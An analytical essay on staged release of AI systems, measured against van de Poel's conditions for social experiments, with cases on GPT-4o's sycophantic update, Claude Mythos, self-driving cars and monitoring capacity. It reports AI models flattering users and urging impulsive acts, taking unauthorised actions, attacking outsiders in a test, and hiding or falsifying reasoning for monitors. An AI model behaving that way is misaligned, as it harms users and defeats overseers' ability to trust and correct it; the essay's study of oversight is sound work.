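Van de Poel replaces consent with sixteen conditions derived from medical ethics. Seven limit harm, beginning with the rule of necessity. Experimenters should also contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, monitor the results while respecting privacy, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should avoid locking society into the technology or weakening society's ability to recover from surprises. Two more conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility, including responsibility for stopping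 the experiment.

Another four are about respecting people's autonomy. The experimenters should inform the people affected, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, give people some influence over how the experiment runs, and let them withdraw. The last three concern justice. The experimenters should exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection, or make sure they particularly benefit. They should also distribute risks and benefits fairly. Any harm should be reversible, and if it isn't, they should compensate the victims.

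These duties hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and van de Poel insists that they are not a checklist. That makes the framework flexible, but a company that judges its own release can usually think of an overriding reason. The condition on benefits is also easy to meet, because almost any popular product can be expected to do some good. Van de Poel doesn't ask experimenters to show that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody knows enough about a new technology to compare them. Protecting people therefore depends mostly on the conditions on monitoring and stopping.

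### The developers' case for learning from real use

In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly fluent text, because it feared misuse. It released a small version in February and larger ones over the next nine months while it looked for signs of harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes this approach as treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. The company used to expect very powerful AI to arrive in a single sudden moment that people could only practise for. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that releasing a system helps safety because the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

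OpenAI's best evidence comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. While employees had limited, monitored access to it, the model began taking unauthorised actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added software that monitors each task throughout and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

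That is close to what van de Poel asks for, although OpenAI judged its own results and published no rule set in advance. The case is still evidence for small releases. OpenAI could fix the problem because few people had the model and the company could withdraw it.

The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praises the clarity of OpenAI's essay on its approach but rejects several of its key assumptions. One doubtful assumption is that each failure will be small enough to survive and similar enough to the next one to help predict it. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models don't settle how later ones will behave. It says if the risks become unacceptable, it may restrict a model to trusted users, or release only tools and discoveries the model has produced.

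### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a staged release concerns GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In spring 2025, engineers built many candidate versions of an update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

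According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the company's offline tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Steven Adler, who once led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, complains in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests. Anthropic had already built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

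Staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. OpenAI writes that the testers were more concerned about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about sycophancy. Either way, it gave users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

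The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. HH praised terrible business ideas. More seriously, as OpenAI acknowledged, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

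OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, but not whether users became more certain of false beliefs, quarrelled with their families or slept badly. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people tend to rate flattery highly, as Cheng and colleagues found.

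The full release exposed the chatbot's flattery quickly because users complained in public. But complaints are a poor way to detect harm to the people most deceived by flattery, because someone who believes the praise sees nothing to report.

OpenAI also went back to a version with the same fault, the late-March version GG, because it did not want to lose gains in maths and coding. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG. If each version is slightly more sycophantic than the one it replaces, every A/B test can look acceptable while the product becomes much more sycophantic over time. A company can catch this by also testing each candidate against a fixed standard.

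Some of the worst outcomes had nothing to do with HH. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died on 11 April, two weeks before HH was released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these crises would have happened anyway, or which version of the chatbot made things worse.

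OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also planned an optional early phase for users who want to try new versions and give feedback, which would shift more of the early risk to people who have accepted it. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch over the model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake had been letting test results overrule these "vibe checks". Testers' impressions will sometimes be wrong too, and a company that delayed a launch over every one of them might never release anything. In this case, the sensible response would have been to wait a few weeks and build the missing sycophancy test.

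The promise doesn't specify who can block a launch or on what evidence, and the pressure to launch remains. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, flattered users less, and psychiatrists at Stanford judged it better at recognising mental health problems. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

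### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company published a 244-page description of the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and gave selected organisations access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give defenders a head start. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the project began with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more.

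On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic reserved a second model, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners. *Behold Mythos!* notes that the company did not design it to be safe for general use.

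The partners in the first stage had agreed to take part and knew roughly what they were getting. Outsiders had not agreed, though they would have suffered if a partner had misused the model or let it leak. They also stood to gain, because the partners were repairing software these outsiders rely on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that access went first to companies and volunteer programmers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people. Researchers who run challenge trials protect outsiders by isolating the volunteers. Anthropic similarly limited access, and it also made outsiders harder to hurt before it let more people in.

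The protection was uneven. A small hospital that runs its own old software wasn't on the list. It benefits from repairs to common programs only if someone there installs them, and from June it faced the same attackers as everyone else. Under van de Poel's condition on fair shares, Anthropic would have to ask who was still unprotected before moving to the next stage.

As an experiment, the first stage couldn't show whether Fable's safeguards would stop a determined stranger, which was the most important question about the second stage. The partners wanted to fix software and had little reason to attack the filters. Red-teamers could try, but the public release was the first large test of the safeguards. Fable's customers accepted Anthropic's terms, but the companies they might attack did not. Anthropic can withdraw the model, though doing so wouldn't recover data already stolen from those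 companies.

A model can endanger the public even when it is withheld from release. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during one of Anthropic's tests.

Outsiders interrupted one of these releases. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and that the company restored it to some US organisations with the government's approval after export controls were lifted. A government can evidently halt a staged release, but export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to protecting people at home.

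### Self-driving cars on public roads

Van de Poel mentions automated driving as an experimental technology. This example shows the position of outsiders especially clearly, because passengers in a test car have chosen to get in, while pedestrians can avoid the test only by staying off the road.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the number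 of operators per car from two to one. Uber had removed protections that strangers unknowingly relied on, as Anthropic did when it removed its filters for hacking tests.

It is hard to test self-driving cars without exposing the public to some risk, because fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles it would take to show that the cars were safer than human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a chance of e^(−1.09m) of driving m hundred million miles without a death, which falls to 5% when m is about 2.75. A company would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles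 an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Companies can learn sooner from milder events. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, reported on 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places. Waymo was evaluating its own cars, but if the figure is even roughly right, pedestrians are now benefiting from tests whose risks they never accepted, whereas a bystander whose data an AI agent steals gets no such benefit.

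California also requires companies to get state approval for each stage, with one permit to test cars with a driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented how safe the cars were. State regulators had approved Cruise's expansion that summer despite opposition from city officials. Cruise had approval from a legitimate public body, as van de Poel requires, but the people on the streets had little influence over the experiment.

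### Can companies safely release their strongest models?

By November 2026, some people who build AI systems doubted that any series of stages would make release safe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her about models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently.

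One of the reported problems undermines staged release in particular. The sources said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A company widens access because the system behaved well in the previous stage. If a model can tell when people are watching closely, its good behaviour in a small, closely monitored stage is weak evidence of how it will behave in a larger one.

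OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's own incidents show that it is right about internal models, but that is a reason to be more careful with them inside the company, not to release them. Neither company told outsiders what result would make it stop.

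Disagreement among experts doesn't amount to equipoise here. Some of them think a release could endanger people worldwide who have no say in it, and a company can't limit such a danger to the customers who signed up.

Critics have long complained that AI companies experiment on the public. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026) made this charge as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (Frances, 2026), two software specialists told the psychiatrist Allen Frances that it was unconscionable to use the public as guinea pigs and discover dangers only after users are harmed. They want companies to test chatbots on simulated patients before release, in conversations of up to 100 exchanges. They were developing such tests, hoped to sell them, and had not yet checked them with practising clinicians.

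OpenAI responds to this kind of criticism by saying that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. That is true, but it would not excuse the release of HH, because the flattery was in the chatbot's replies, where even a crude simulation could have revealed it. Real use is necessary to learn how the replies affect people, and a company that relies on it for that purpose owes its users more than a product update. Most of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had no notice, no way to opt out and no outside reviewer, which left them less protected than test subjects.

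### Is monitoring fast enough?

OpenAI decided to withdraw HH about three days after its release began. That was fast, but the fault was obvious to anyone who asked HH about a bad business idea. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress at the time. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

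OpenAI has since added several kinds of monitoring. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes OpenAI software that checks content as it appears and redirects sensitive conversations. OpenAI also has AI judges review millions of conversations for misbehaviour, including some that users seem not to have noticed. This could partly correct the bias in public complaints.

Human reviewers are much slower than software. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. If 1.2 million people express suicidal intent in a week and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the company needs 2,500 full-time reviewers for that danger alone.

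A company can judge a release from a sample of conversations. A small team could read a few thousand, chosen at random from the old and new versions, and learn within days whether a common fault such as flattery had become worse. Helping the people in those conversations requires finding each person in danger while there is still time, and a company can fail completely at this even if it judges the release well. If it uses ordinary users to learn whether a system is safe, it should have staff for both jobs before the release begins.

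Even instant detection can't reveal a harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a chatbot's effect on delusions takes eight weeks to appear, and the company starts with 10,000 users and doubles the number every week. By the time the first group reaches eight weeks, 2.56 million people have the system, and every earlier weekly check has found no effect. To expose fewer people, the company would have to limit the system to the first 10,000 users for the full eight weeks.

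It would also have to leave the system unchanged for that long. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and HH arrived about a month after GG. Someone whose delusion grew over six months might have talked to three versions, and the company could not then learn from monitoring which one to withdraw. It could find out by asking volunteers to stay on one version for longer, with a clinician checking on them, while everyone else moved to newer versions.
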